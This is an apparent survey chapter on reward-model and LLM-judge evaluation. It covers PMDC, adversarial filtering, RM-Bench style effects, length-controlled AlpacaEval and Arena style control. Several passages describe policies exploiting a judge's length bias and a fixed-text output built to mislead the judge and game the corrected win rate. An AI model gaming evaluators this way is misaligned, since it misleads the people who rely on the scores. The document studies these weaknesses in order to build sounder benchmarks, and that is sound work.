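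where s is the rescaled score. If A scores the first answer 0.6 points higher and B scores it 0.3 points lower, D is 0.9. For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, the researchers kept the ten answer pairs with the largest D, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better answer in each, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the wins and losses into a ranking.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of the pairs selected for it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, though it ranks much higher on RewardBench 2. The ranking barely changed when Luo and colleagues repeated the process with new samples of prompts and language models, whereas randomly chosen pairs gave unstable rankings.

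The last-placed model's 24.9% means that, where it disagreed most sharply with a rival, the judge usually agreed with the rival. It does not mean that the model is wrong three times out of four overall. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the agreement rates would average about 50% however good the models were. The ten rates here average 49.9%.

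PMDC can also miss biases that the reward models share. If all ten overrate long answers to a similar degree, their preferences don't diverge, so the method doesn't prioritize the pairs that would reveal the bias. The rescaling can affect the selection too, because one extreme score shrinks all the other gaps for that model.

The ranking also depends on the judge. On a sample of 200 selected pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, but some of its choices may still reflect a bias toward detail. In one printed example, the question is what happens if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth and trace it to the same 1958 Disney film. Luo and colleagues count a reward model's choice of the shorter answer as length bias, but a reader could reasonably prefer either.

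### How filtering concentrates label errors

The cube pair, in which the answer labeled correct is wrong, illustrates a general problem with keeping the pairs that an evaluator gets wrong. The evaluator can appear to fail because it made a mistake or because the pair is mislabeled.

Take 1,000 pairs in which 3% of the labels are wrong, and an evaluator that picks the truly better answer 90% of the time:

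| | Correct label | Wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Evaluator disagrees with the label | 97 | 27 | 124 |

Among the 970 correctly labelled pairs, the evaluator makes 97 mistakes. Among the 30 mislabelled ones, it finds the better answer 27 times, and each of these counts as an error. A benchmark maker who keeps only the apparent errors is left with 124 pairs, of which 27, or about 22%, have the wrong label. In general, if a share e of the labels is wrong and the evaluator's accuracy is a, the share of wrong labels after filtering is

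$$\frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

A more accurate evaluator increases the share of surviving pairs that are mislabelled. At 97% accuracy, its error rate equals that of the labels, and half of the surviving pairs are mislabelled. The formula assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate on mislabelled pairs, which are probably harder than average. If it found the better answer in only 60% of them, the mislabelled share in the first example would fall to about 16%, which is still five times the original rate.

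The remedy is to check the labels after filtering, as Zeng and colleagues did. In this example, filtering also narrows the pairs people have to check from 1,000 to 124. PMDC avoids this mechanism because it selects pairs before anyone labels them, although its judge can still make mistakes.

### Why models like the filter score lowest

The same 124 pairs show how filtering changes the scores of other evaluators. The evaluator used as the filter scores 0%. A perfect evaluator scores 78%, because it disagrees with the 27 wrong labels. A second evaluator that is also 90% accurate, but makes mistakes unrelated to the filter's, scores about 73%. If it instead shares half of the filter's mistakes, with the same overall accuracy, it scores about 40%.

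The last two evaluators are equally good on ordinary pairs, but their scores on the filtered test differ by 32 points because one resembles the filter more closely than the other. Models that share the filter's base model or have similar training data are likely to make the same mistakes as the filter, so their scores tend to drop the most.

LLMBar's results fit this pattern. On the unfiltered Natural pairs, ChatGPT scored 79% and the reward model trained on human labels scored 70%. On the Adversarial pairs, which were filtered using ChatGPT, ChatGPT scored 32% and the reward model scored 38%. The two sets differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole reversal, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts ChatGPT at a disadvantage. They also warn of a possible bias in GPT-4's favour on GPTOut, because GPT-4 wrote the rejected responses and might find them easier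 to recognise.

A filtered score also doesn't estimate everyday accuracy, because the benchmark maker removed easy pairs that such an estimate would have to include in proportion to how often they occur. As a judge, GPT-4 scored 73.1% on Adversarial pairs and 93.5% on Natural ones. The lower figure measures how well it handles polished but bad responses, not how often users will encounter them.

### Published criticism and replies

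The most direct test of these effects predates reward-model benchmarks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a filtering algorithm called AFLite on four language-understanding datasets. AFLite uses a chosen model to turn each test item into a numerical representation, then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data. It removes the test items that most classifiers get right and repeats the process until few new items qualify for removal. The researchers ran AFLite with each of 18 models as the filter and evaluated all 18 on the remaining items.

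Stronger filters produced harder tests. On MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter, and a model did much worse when it shared a base model with the filter. Items on which human annotators disagreed were more likely to survive filtering, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most contested labels.

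Phang and colleagues qualify each of these findings. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can change their ranking, so some of the instability may be noise from a very hard test. On the two commonsense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, models that were stronger before filtering still tended to rank higher. Disagreement among annotators doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues conclude that adversarial test sets remain usable if researchers take these effects into account.

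Le Bras and colleagues (2020) had earlier defended AFLite by showing that models trained on filtered data did better on datasets from other sources. This result supports filtering training data, but it doesn't address the criticism about rankings, because a dataset can be useful for training and still give unfair comparisons between models.

LLMBar provides a better case for filtering for evaluation. Zeng and colleagues ran the same judges on three earlier datasets and found that weak and strong judges performed similarly, so those datasets were no help in choosing between them. LLMBar's Adversarial pairs clearly separated the weak judges from the strong ones. The human check also seems to have prevented the problem with contested labels, since agreement on the Adversarial sample was at least as high as on the Natural one (95% against 90%). But the selection still depended on ChatGPT, because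 the people checking saw only the pairs that ChatGPT's votes had left in.

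## Comparing every style with every other

Adversarial filtering searches for pairs in which the wrong answer has the more appealing style, but Liu and colleagues created such pairs deliberately for RM-Bench. They had GPT-4o put every answer into three styles, then compared each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one. Unlike Arena-StyleConflict, RM-Bench keeps the pairs in which the right answer has the more appealing style, so it can reveal a bias towards short answers as well as towards long ones.

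### Three versions and nine pairings

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with headings and lists, so the researchers used its original answers as the most elaborate version. They prompted it to remove the Markdown without changing the content, which gave a detailed plain-text answer, and then to summarise that answer into a concise one. They chose length and Markdown as the two style features following Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers.

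Each prompt therefore has three chosen and three rejected responses, which make nine pairs. The matrix below shows how RM-Bench classifies them. Each cell gives the average length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, in tokens, calculated from the published averages for the chat domain.

| Chosen response | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
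|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal (0) | Hard (−366) | Hard (−449) |
| Detailed | Easy (+311) | Normal (−55) | Hard (−138) |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy (+383) | Easy (+17) | Normal (−66) |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the chosen response has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal cells, where the styles match. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the rejected response has the more elaborate style.

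The 1,327 prompts yield 11,943 comparisons. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four domains' accuracies, so the 129 chat prompts count as much as the 529 maths prompts.

A reward model that always favoured the more elaborate answer would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal, where the answers don't differ in style, and 0% on Hard. One that always favoured the plainer answer would score 0%, about 50% and 100%. Both would average about 50%, the same as guessing, so a preference for a style cannot raise the overall average by itself. A reward model that judged only content would have about the same accuracy on all three splits.

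### Results in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested 36 reward models, and 26 of them scored below 50% on Hard. These five show the range of patterns:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
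| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

The Skywork model had the highest average. Its Hard accuracy was 46.6%, which the paper's abstract calls an average performance. Nemotron, which has about 40 times as many parameters, did better on Hard and worse on the other two splits. The last model in the table comes close to judging by style alone.

Skywork's overall Hard accuracy was 46.6%, but it scored only 28.4% in maths, 30.7% in code and 33.9% in chat. In the safety domain it scored 97.2% on harmful prompts and 89.6% on harmless ones. Without safety, its overall Hard accuracy would be 31.0%. The safety pairs are easier because their answers differ so much. One prompt asks how to get past a bank's security, and the two answers are a refusal and a plan for a robbery. In maths, the two answers may differ only in one step of a derivation.

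Some models' reliance on style also changes with the subject. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 64.9% on Easy and 67.4% on Hard in maths, so style made little difference. In chat, it scored 92.4% on Easy and 23.7% on Hard.

Nemotron scores each answer separately for correctness and verbosity. The researchers plotted both scores for the concise and detailed versions of each answer. If the separation worked, right answers would get higher correctness scores than wrong ones at either length, but this happened clearly only in the safety domain. In maths and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so the separate correctness score did not help much.

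### How large the style effect is

Accuracies do not directly show how strongly style affects a reward model's preferences compared with content, because a difference of ten percentage points reflects a larger effect near 90% than near 50%. The following calculation puts both effects on one scale. It is based on the published accuracies but does not appear in the RM-Bench paper.

Suppose that the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score varies from pair to pair along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. When the styles match, the average gap is c, the content effect. A favourable style adds s, the style effect, and an unfavourable one subtracts it. Then

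$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(c+s), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(c), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(c-s)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Reversing Φ turns an accuracy into a normal quantile, which here is the average gap behind it. An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a gap of 0, and 84% to a gap of about 1.

Skywork's accuracies of 89.0% (Easy), 74.7% (Normal) and 46.6% (Hard) become 1.23, 0.67 and −0.09. The content effect is the Normal figure, 0.67, and the style effect is half the difference between Easy and Hard, (1.23 + 0.09)/2 = 0.66. Because the two effects are about equal, they nearly cancel when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and the reward model's accuracy is close to chance.

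The result assumes that style helps the chosen response as much as it helps the rejected one, that the content effect is the same whatever the styles, and that the gaps follow a normal curve with the same spread in all three splits. If all this held, the Normal quantile would lie midway between the other two, at 0.57, but it is 0.67. All five models in the table above miss the midpoint in the same direction, which would happen if the gaps varied more when the styles differ. That is plausible, because Easy and Hard each mix small style differences with large ones. Allowing for a wider spread in those two splits raises Skywork's style effect from 0.66 to about 0.76.

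The calculation also treats four very different domains as one. Repeating it for each part of the benchmark gives a less favourable picture of the Skywork model:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Maths | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 | 1.51 | 0.27 |
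| Safety, harmful prompts | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 2.27 | 0.20 |

Style has a larger effect than content in chat, maths and code, twice as large in maths and more than three times as large in code. The two effects look equal overall only because the safety pairs are so easy.

Even a style effect this large lowers the overall average only slightly, because gains on Easy offset most of the losses on Hard. If Skywork had no style preference and kept its Normal accuracy, it would score 74.7% on all three splits, raising its average from 70.1% to 74.7%.

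### When a high Hard score reflects a taste for short answers

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the second-highest Hard accuracy of the 36 models, at 69.4%, about 13 points above Nemotron. But its accuracy was only 57.5% on Easy, where the right answer is the more elaborate one, compared with 67.6% on Normal. This suggests a preference for short, plain answers, because a model unaffected by style would have similar accuracy on all three. By the calculation above, its content effect is 0.46 and its style effect is −0.16.

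Hard accuracy can be misleading on its own, as the maths results show. SOLAR scored 60.0% on Hard and Skywork scored 28.4%, but on Normal SOLAR scored 52.3%, barely better than guessing, while Skywork scored 65.9%. A developer who chose between them by Hard accuracy would pick the model that was worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. On harmful prompts, SOLAR's Easy accuracy was 46.7%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time when the refusal was more elaborate.

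In chat, SOLAR's Normal accuracy of 82.7% was the highest of any model tested, and its Easy and Hard accuracies were 72.9% and 80.3%. Answer length may have helped it a little, because rejected responses in the two detailed styles are longer on average than chosen ones.

The preference for short answers may come from the way the researchers obtained SOLAR's scores. SOLAR is a chat model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Such a model has no built-in score for an answer. Liu and colleagues calculated one by comparing how probable the answer is under the trained model and under a reference model, usually the model from which training started:

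$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This leaves out a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so length directly affects the score. When no reference model is available, they set its probability to 1. Each additional token then lowers the score unless the model is certain of it, which strongly favours short answers. They do not say whether this applies to SOLAR.

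With a reference model, the preference can be for either elaborate or plain answers. Two 13-billion-parameter Tülu models trained on the same human preference data differed in this way. The ordinary reward model favoured elaborate answers, with accuracies of 69.2% on Easy, 61.4% on Normal and 49.7% on Hard. The DPO model favoured plain ones, with 53.6%, 63.0% and 69.6%. On three other datasets, both kinds of model favoured elaborate answers. Besides SOLAR and this DPO model, two of the 36 models also scored higher on Hard than on Easy.

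Wang and colleagues saw the same reversal in 2026 when they tried to remove length bias by reweighting training pairs according to length alone. Hard accuracy rose above Easy accuracy, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell much further than with their main method.

Overall averages hide these opposite biases. BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR averaged 64.9% and 64.8%, but BTRM-Qwen2-7B scored 56 points higher on Easy than on Hard, while SOLAR scored 12 points lower. Interpreting a Hard score therefore also requires Normal accuracy, which shows how well the model detects errors, and Easy accuracy, which shows whether it has the opposite bias.

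### Scores from 2025 and 2026

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) appears to report the highest published scores that include all three splits, and Wang and colleagues still used its table as their overview of the field in September 2026. The Skywork team trained reward models with at most eight billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs, selected by human annotators and language models together. For an experimental "40M" version, they added pairs they had discarded, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped.

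The table compares some of these models with INF-ORM, the best older model in the same paper, and with the standard reward model that Wang and colleagues trained as their baseline. The last two columns are calculated as above.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B baseline (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
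| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 1.87 | 0.23 |

The best of these models get only 6.5% of Hard comparisons wrong, so the 2024 finding that leading reward models fall below chance is out of date. The old pattern persists where the training data have not changed, as in the Gemma baseline. Wang and colleagues trained it on a dataset from the first Skywork generation, and its Hard accuracy was 21.4% in maths, 29.1% in code and 29.9% in chat.

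*Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes the smaller differences between splits to less biased training data, but the calculation suggests that better detection of errors contributed more. If INF-ORM's content effect rose to match that of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and its style effect stayed the same, the formula would put its Hard accuracy at about 84%. Changing only the style effect to match would put it at about 67%. These estimates are rough because the formula overstates Hard accuracy by about three points for both models.

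Size doesn't fully explain the improvement either. Among the models built on Qwen3, Hard accuracy rose from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at 8 billion, but the Llama model of the same size, trained on the same pairs, reached 86.5%.

Familiarity with RM-Bench's public prompts could explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B also scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, where most prompts are new, while the best competitor in the paper scored 82.1%. But the same model came last in Luo and colleagues' ranking, so a high RM-Bench score evidently does not guarantee a high score on every kind of test.

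### Comparing scores between papers

Recent papers often don't report the three splits separately. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports accuracy by domain, averaged over the splits. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports only an overall score on RM-Bench, which is 91.5% for its best system and 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Even with perfect Easy and Normal scores, a system needs at least 74.5% on Hard to average 91.5%, so averages this high rule out a very poor score on any split. An average in the seventies could hide a much lower score on one split.

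*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an average. Its reward model is generative, meaning that it writes an assessment before choosing an answer. The assessment separates differences that matter, such as factual errors, from those that don't, such as length. The eight-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% overall and 73.1% in chat, but without the splits we can't tell whether it ignores length and formatting as intended. The paper also claims that its model surpasses all open-source reward models, but the comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2.

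Published scores for the same model can differ considerably. InternLM2-20B-Reward has a Hard accuracy of 50.7% in the original RM-Bench results and 62.8% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also gives an older model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an overall score of 64.7%, while *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) gives it 72.4%. The lower score comes from an Easy accuracy of 70.5%, which is oddly below the model's Normal accuracy of 74.2%. An Easy accuracy of 93.7% would bring the overall score to 72.4%, so the 70.5% may be a mistake. *Skywork-Reward-V2* has at least one other slip, since its text gives INF-ORM a 36-point gap between Normal and Hard accuracy but its table shows 26 points.

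Differences in averaging are less serious. The 2024 results give the harmful and harmless parts of the safety domain equal weight, whereas Wang and colleagues weight them by number of prompts, following the official scoring code. For the first Skywork model, this changes Hard accuracy from 46.6% to 46.9%. Hard accuracy also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points over five runs of the Gemma baseline.

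### Objections to the design

The main objection is that shortening an answer also removes information, and RM-Bench's concise chat answers are about a ninth as long as the detailed ones. A Hard pair may therefore compare one correct sentence with several paragraphs that contain a single planted error. To show GPT-4o how to plant errors, Liu and colleagues gave it examples such as a list of web browsers with two operating systems added. Some readers might find a long answer with such an error more useful than a short, correct one. RM-Bench always counts the correct answer as better, which is reasonable for testing factual accuracy, but a reward model that prefers the longer answer may be responding to its information rather than its length.

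In maths, the concise versions leave out steps. A reward model that cannot check the result may reasonably give a lower score to a solution that shows less working. Low Hard accuracy in maths could therefore come partly from the missing steps.

Rewriting can also change how wrong an answer is. In the rounding task described earlier, the concise wrong answer has the same faulty code as the detailed one but leaves out the false claim about Python's rounding, so a Hard pair with the detailed answer contains an extra clue that this answer is wrong. The researchers describe checks on the original answers but none on the rewritten ones.

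Removing the Markdown was meant to leave the content alone, yet it shortened the answers too:

| Average tokens in the chosen response | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Maths | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

In the safety domain, the Markdown versions are more than twice as long, and the tokens used by formatting symbols are unlikely to account for the difference. In one printed example, the Markdown version of a refusal adds a section of advice on teamwork in video games. The matrix therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of formatting from that of length.

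Wang and colleagues found indirect evidence that length matters more than formatting. They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected a reward model's results on the three splits, then weighted the pairs to narrow the gap between Easy and Hard. Pairs in which the chosen response was longer tended to get lower weights. The same seemed true of pairs in which the chosen response had more bullet points or headings, but that pattern almost disappeared when the two responses differed in length by fewer than 30 words.

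Another objection is that Normal accuracy, which is supposed to measure content alone, also depends on length. On the diagonal of the matrix, rejected chat responses are longer than chosen ones even when both are in the detailed style. This slightly lowers the Normal accuracy of reward models that favour length and raises that of models that favour brevity. Outside chat, the only sizeable length difference is between the Markdown versions in safety.

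RM-Bench also varies only two style features, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They noticed that one Tülu reward model strongly favoured answers that were code without explanation, and they suspect that others favour stock phrases such as "think step by step". The benchmark has no versions of the answers that isolate the effect of omitting explanations or using stock phrases. It also doesn't vary how confident or flattering an answer sounds, although *One Bias After Another* found biases related to uncertainty and flattery in a group of reward models that included the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

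## Correcting scores for length by regression

RM-Bench controls for length by rewriting the answers. Another approach leaves the answers unchanged and estimates the effect of length afterwards by regression, a statistical method for separating the contributions of several factors to a result. The best-known example, length-controlled AlpacaEval, ranks policies rather than reward models. An LLM judge compares each policy's answers with a baseline's, and the correction then adjusts the ranking. The judge itself still favours long answers, so the correction doesn't help a developer who uses that judge to pick the better of two answers.

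### From a raw win rate to a corrected one

AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to a policy and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo outputs the probability that the policy's answer is better than the baseline's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval originally didn't control for length because people showed biases similar to the judge's in its data. Once it became a public leaderboard, it turned out that policies could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

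Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that policy m beats baseline b on instruction x is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

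The model term is the policy's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, ℓ is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length difference across instructions, and φ is how strongly the verdicts on the policy vary with length. The tanh function levels off towards 1, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. In the instruction term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

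If the two answers are equally long, the length term is zero. The length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains:

$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

In an invented example, a policy has a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient φ of 0.8 and an instruction term of zero. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61. The terms add up to 0.21, which gives a raw win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the corrected win rate is 40%. The policy wins more than half of its comparisons, but the regression estimates that it would lose most of them at equal length. If its answers were three standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would be only 60%, because tanh levels off.

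Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, using all policies, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each policy. Adding a policy to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the scores of the others. Like an ordinary win rate, the corrected rate is 50% when the baseline is compared with itself, and a rate of 40% becomes 60% when the policy and baseline are swapped.

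### Effects on the AlpacaEval ranking

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a policy could raise its score by writing more. They prompted six policies either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The win rates for four of the policies are below, in per cent.

| Policy | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: standard | Corrected: detailed |
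|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

The correction almost removes the effect of the prompt for Mixtral and greatly reduces it for the baseline. For Claude 2.1, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrinks only from 15.2 to 12.1 points. The remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a policy prompted to be brief may leave out something useful, and the corrected rate should then fall.

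Policies with short answers gained most on the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Three open models with PairRM, a reward model, in their names had longer answers than the baseline, and each fell eight places. One of them also used best-of-16 sampling. Dubois and colleagues say these shifts fit the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's length bias. The reward model may have had the same bias, in which case the models could have exploited it without their developers targeting the leaderboard.

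The correction also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking was not corrected for length at the time, so the closer match suggests that the judge had been rewarding length more than Arena's voters did. The match is weaker evidence that the corrected rate tracks quality. Dubois and colleagues treat Arena as a "silver standard" because its users may also attend to surface features and miss factual errors.

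The judge's other biases remain in the corrected figures. Mistral Large had a win rate of 45.5% when it judged its own answers, but 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus. All three judges ranked the five policies compared in the same order.

### Gaming the corrected rate

Developers soon used the length-controlled rate as a target. For example, *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reports as its main result that its training method raised this rate from 22.92% to 51.66% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. It therefore matters whether a policy can raise its corrected rate without giving better answers.

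Dubois and colleagues tested the regression by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a plain version of the regression raised this to 25.9%. Because the cut answers had almost always lost and the full-length ones had won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that GPT-4 would do well if its answers were longer.

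The remedy is to regularise the fit by penalising large values of φ. The fit then attributes poor results to the model term where possible, and to length only for the remainder. This lowered the corrected rate for truncated answers to 12.2%, still more than three times their raw rate, and hardly changed the scores of honest policies.

They also compared two other corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the equally weighted average of two win rates, one on instructions where the policy's answer is longer than the baseline's and one on instructions where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

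| Correction | Correlation with Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced rate fails the truncation test because one of its groups can be very small. If a policy's answer is longer than the baseline's on only ten instructions and wins all ten, that group's 100% win rate makes up half of the total, however badly the policy does on the other 795. Length normalisation withstands truncation best, but Dubois and colleagues chose the regression because it did better on the other two measures and its output is a proper win rate. Dividing a win rate by a function of length doesn't generally preserve its properties.

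Researchers later found a more serious weakness: a "policy" that returned the same text for every instruction could reach a high length-controlled win rate if the text was designed to mislead the judge. Adjusting for length does little to prevent this, because the judge's mistake has nothing to do with length. The regression uses the judge's verdicts as data and can remove only the influence of features that researchers include in it.

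### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, adopted the same approach for human votes. It ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one strength for each language model in place of a score for each answer. In August 2024, its operators added four features of the answers to the fit, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains: length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements. For each feature, the regression uses the relative difference between answers A and B,

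$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

which it then normalises so that the features are comparable. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. Unlike AlpacaEval, which estimates a separate length effect for each policy, Arena estimates one effect per feature for all models together.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong opponent. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore seems to arise because answers with lists tend to be longer.

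The ranks below show what happened to some of the models. Models that were too close to separate share a rank.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus's rank changed much more when LMSYS corrected for Markdown than when it corrected for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. A coefficient describes the effect of a typical difference in style, but a model's change in rank also depends on how unusual its style is. The May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose under one correction and fell under the other, with no net change in rank.

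Here the correction applies to people's preferences, which makes it harder to say what counts as a bias. Headings can make a long answer easier to read, for example, and some voters may have valued them for that reason. LMSYS concedes that choosing which features to control for is partly a matter of interpretation. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) add emoji counts and emotional tone to the controls, but they warn that answers with a positive tone may also tend to be better.

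Style control is still in use. Arena's *FAQ* gives style control as a reason for using the Bradley-Terry model, which is easy to extend with extra features, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies it to a competing ranking. But the size of style's effect varies by task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affects votes differently when models search the web, so since August 2025 the search leaderboard has used the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, without style control, by default.

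In May 2026, Arena added two more terms of the same kind. One offsets voters' tendency to choose the answer on the left, and the other offsets an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. The correction for position is much safer than the one for length. Being on the left doesn't make an answer better, so correcting for it can't remove real differences in quality from the scores, provided that the site assigns models to sides at random.

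### What the regression has to assume

The corrected win rate estimates a counterfactual. Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of policy affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict. They want to isolate the policy's direct effect from the part that passes through length. The regression can recover this direct effect only if nothing besides the policy and the difficulty of the instruction influences both length and the verdict.

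That condition is hard to meet. LMSYS gives the example of a model explaining its steps on a reasoning question. The explanation makes the answer longer and also more likely to be right. The regression has a term for length but none for correctness, so it attributes part of the gain from better reasoning to length, and the correction then removes that part.

In the invented example above, length contributed 0.61 and the corrected win rate was 40%. Suppose half of this contribution came from useful content in the longer answers and half from the judge's preference for length. Removing only the second half would give a win rate of about 48%. The verdicts don't show how the contribution splits, so a user who sees 40% can't tell whether the policy is padding its answers or explaining things properly.

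The regression also assumes that length matters equally on every instruction. The coefficient φ varies by policy but not by question, so 200 extra words have the same estimated effect in an essay on the causes of a war as in a reply that should have been a single date, as long as the policy's answers differ in length from the baseline's by the same amount. Bu and colleagues object to uniform corrections of reward models because some questions call for longer answers than others, and that objection also applies here.

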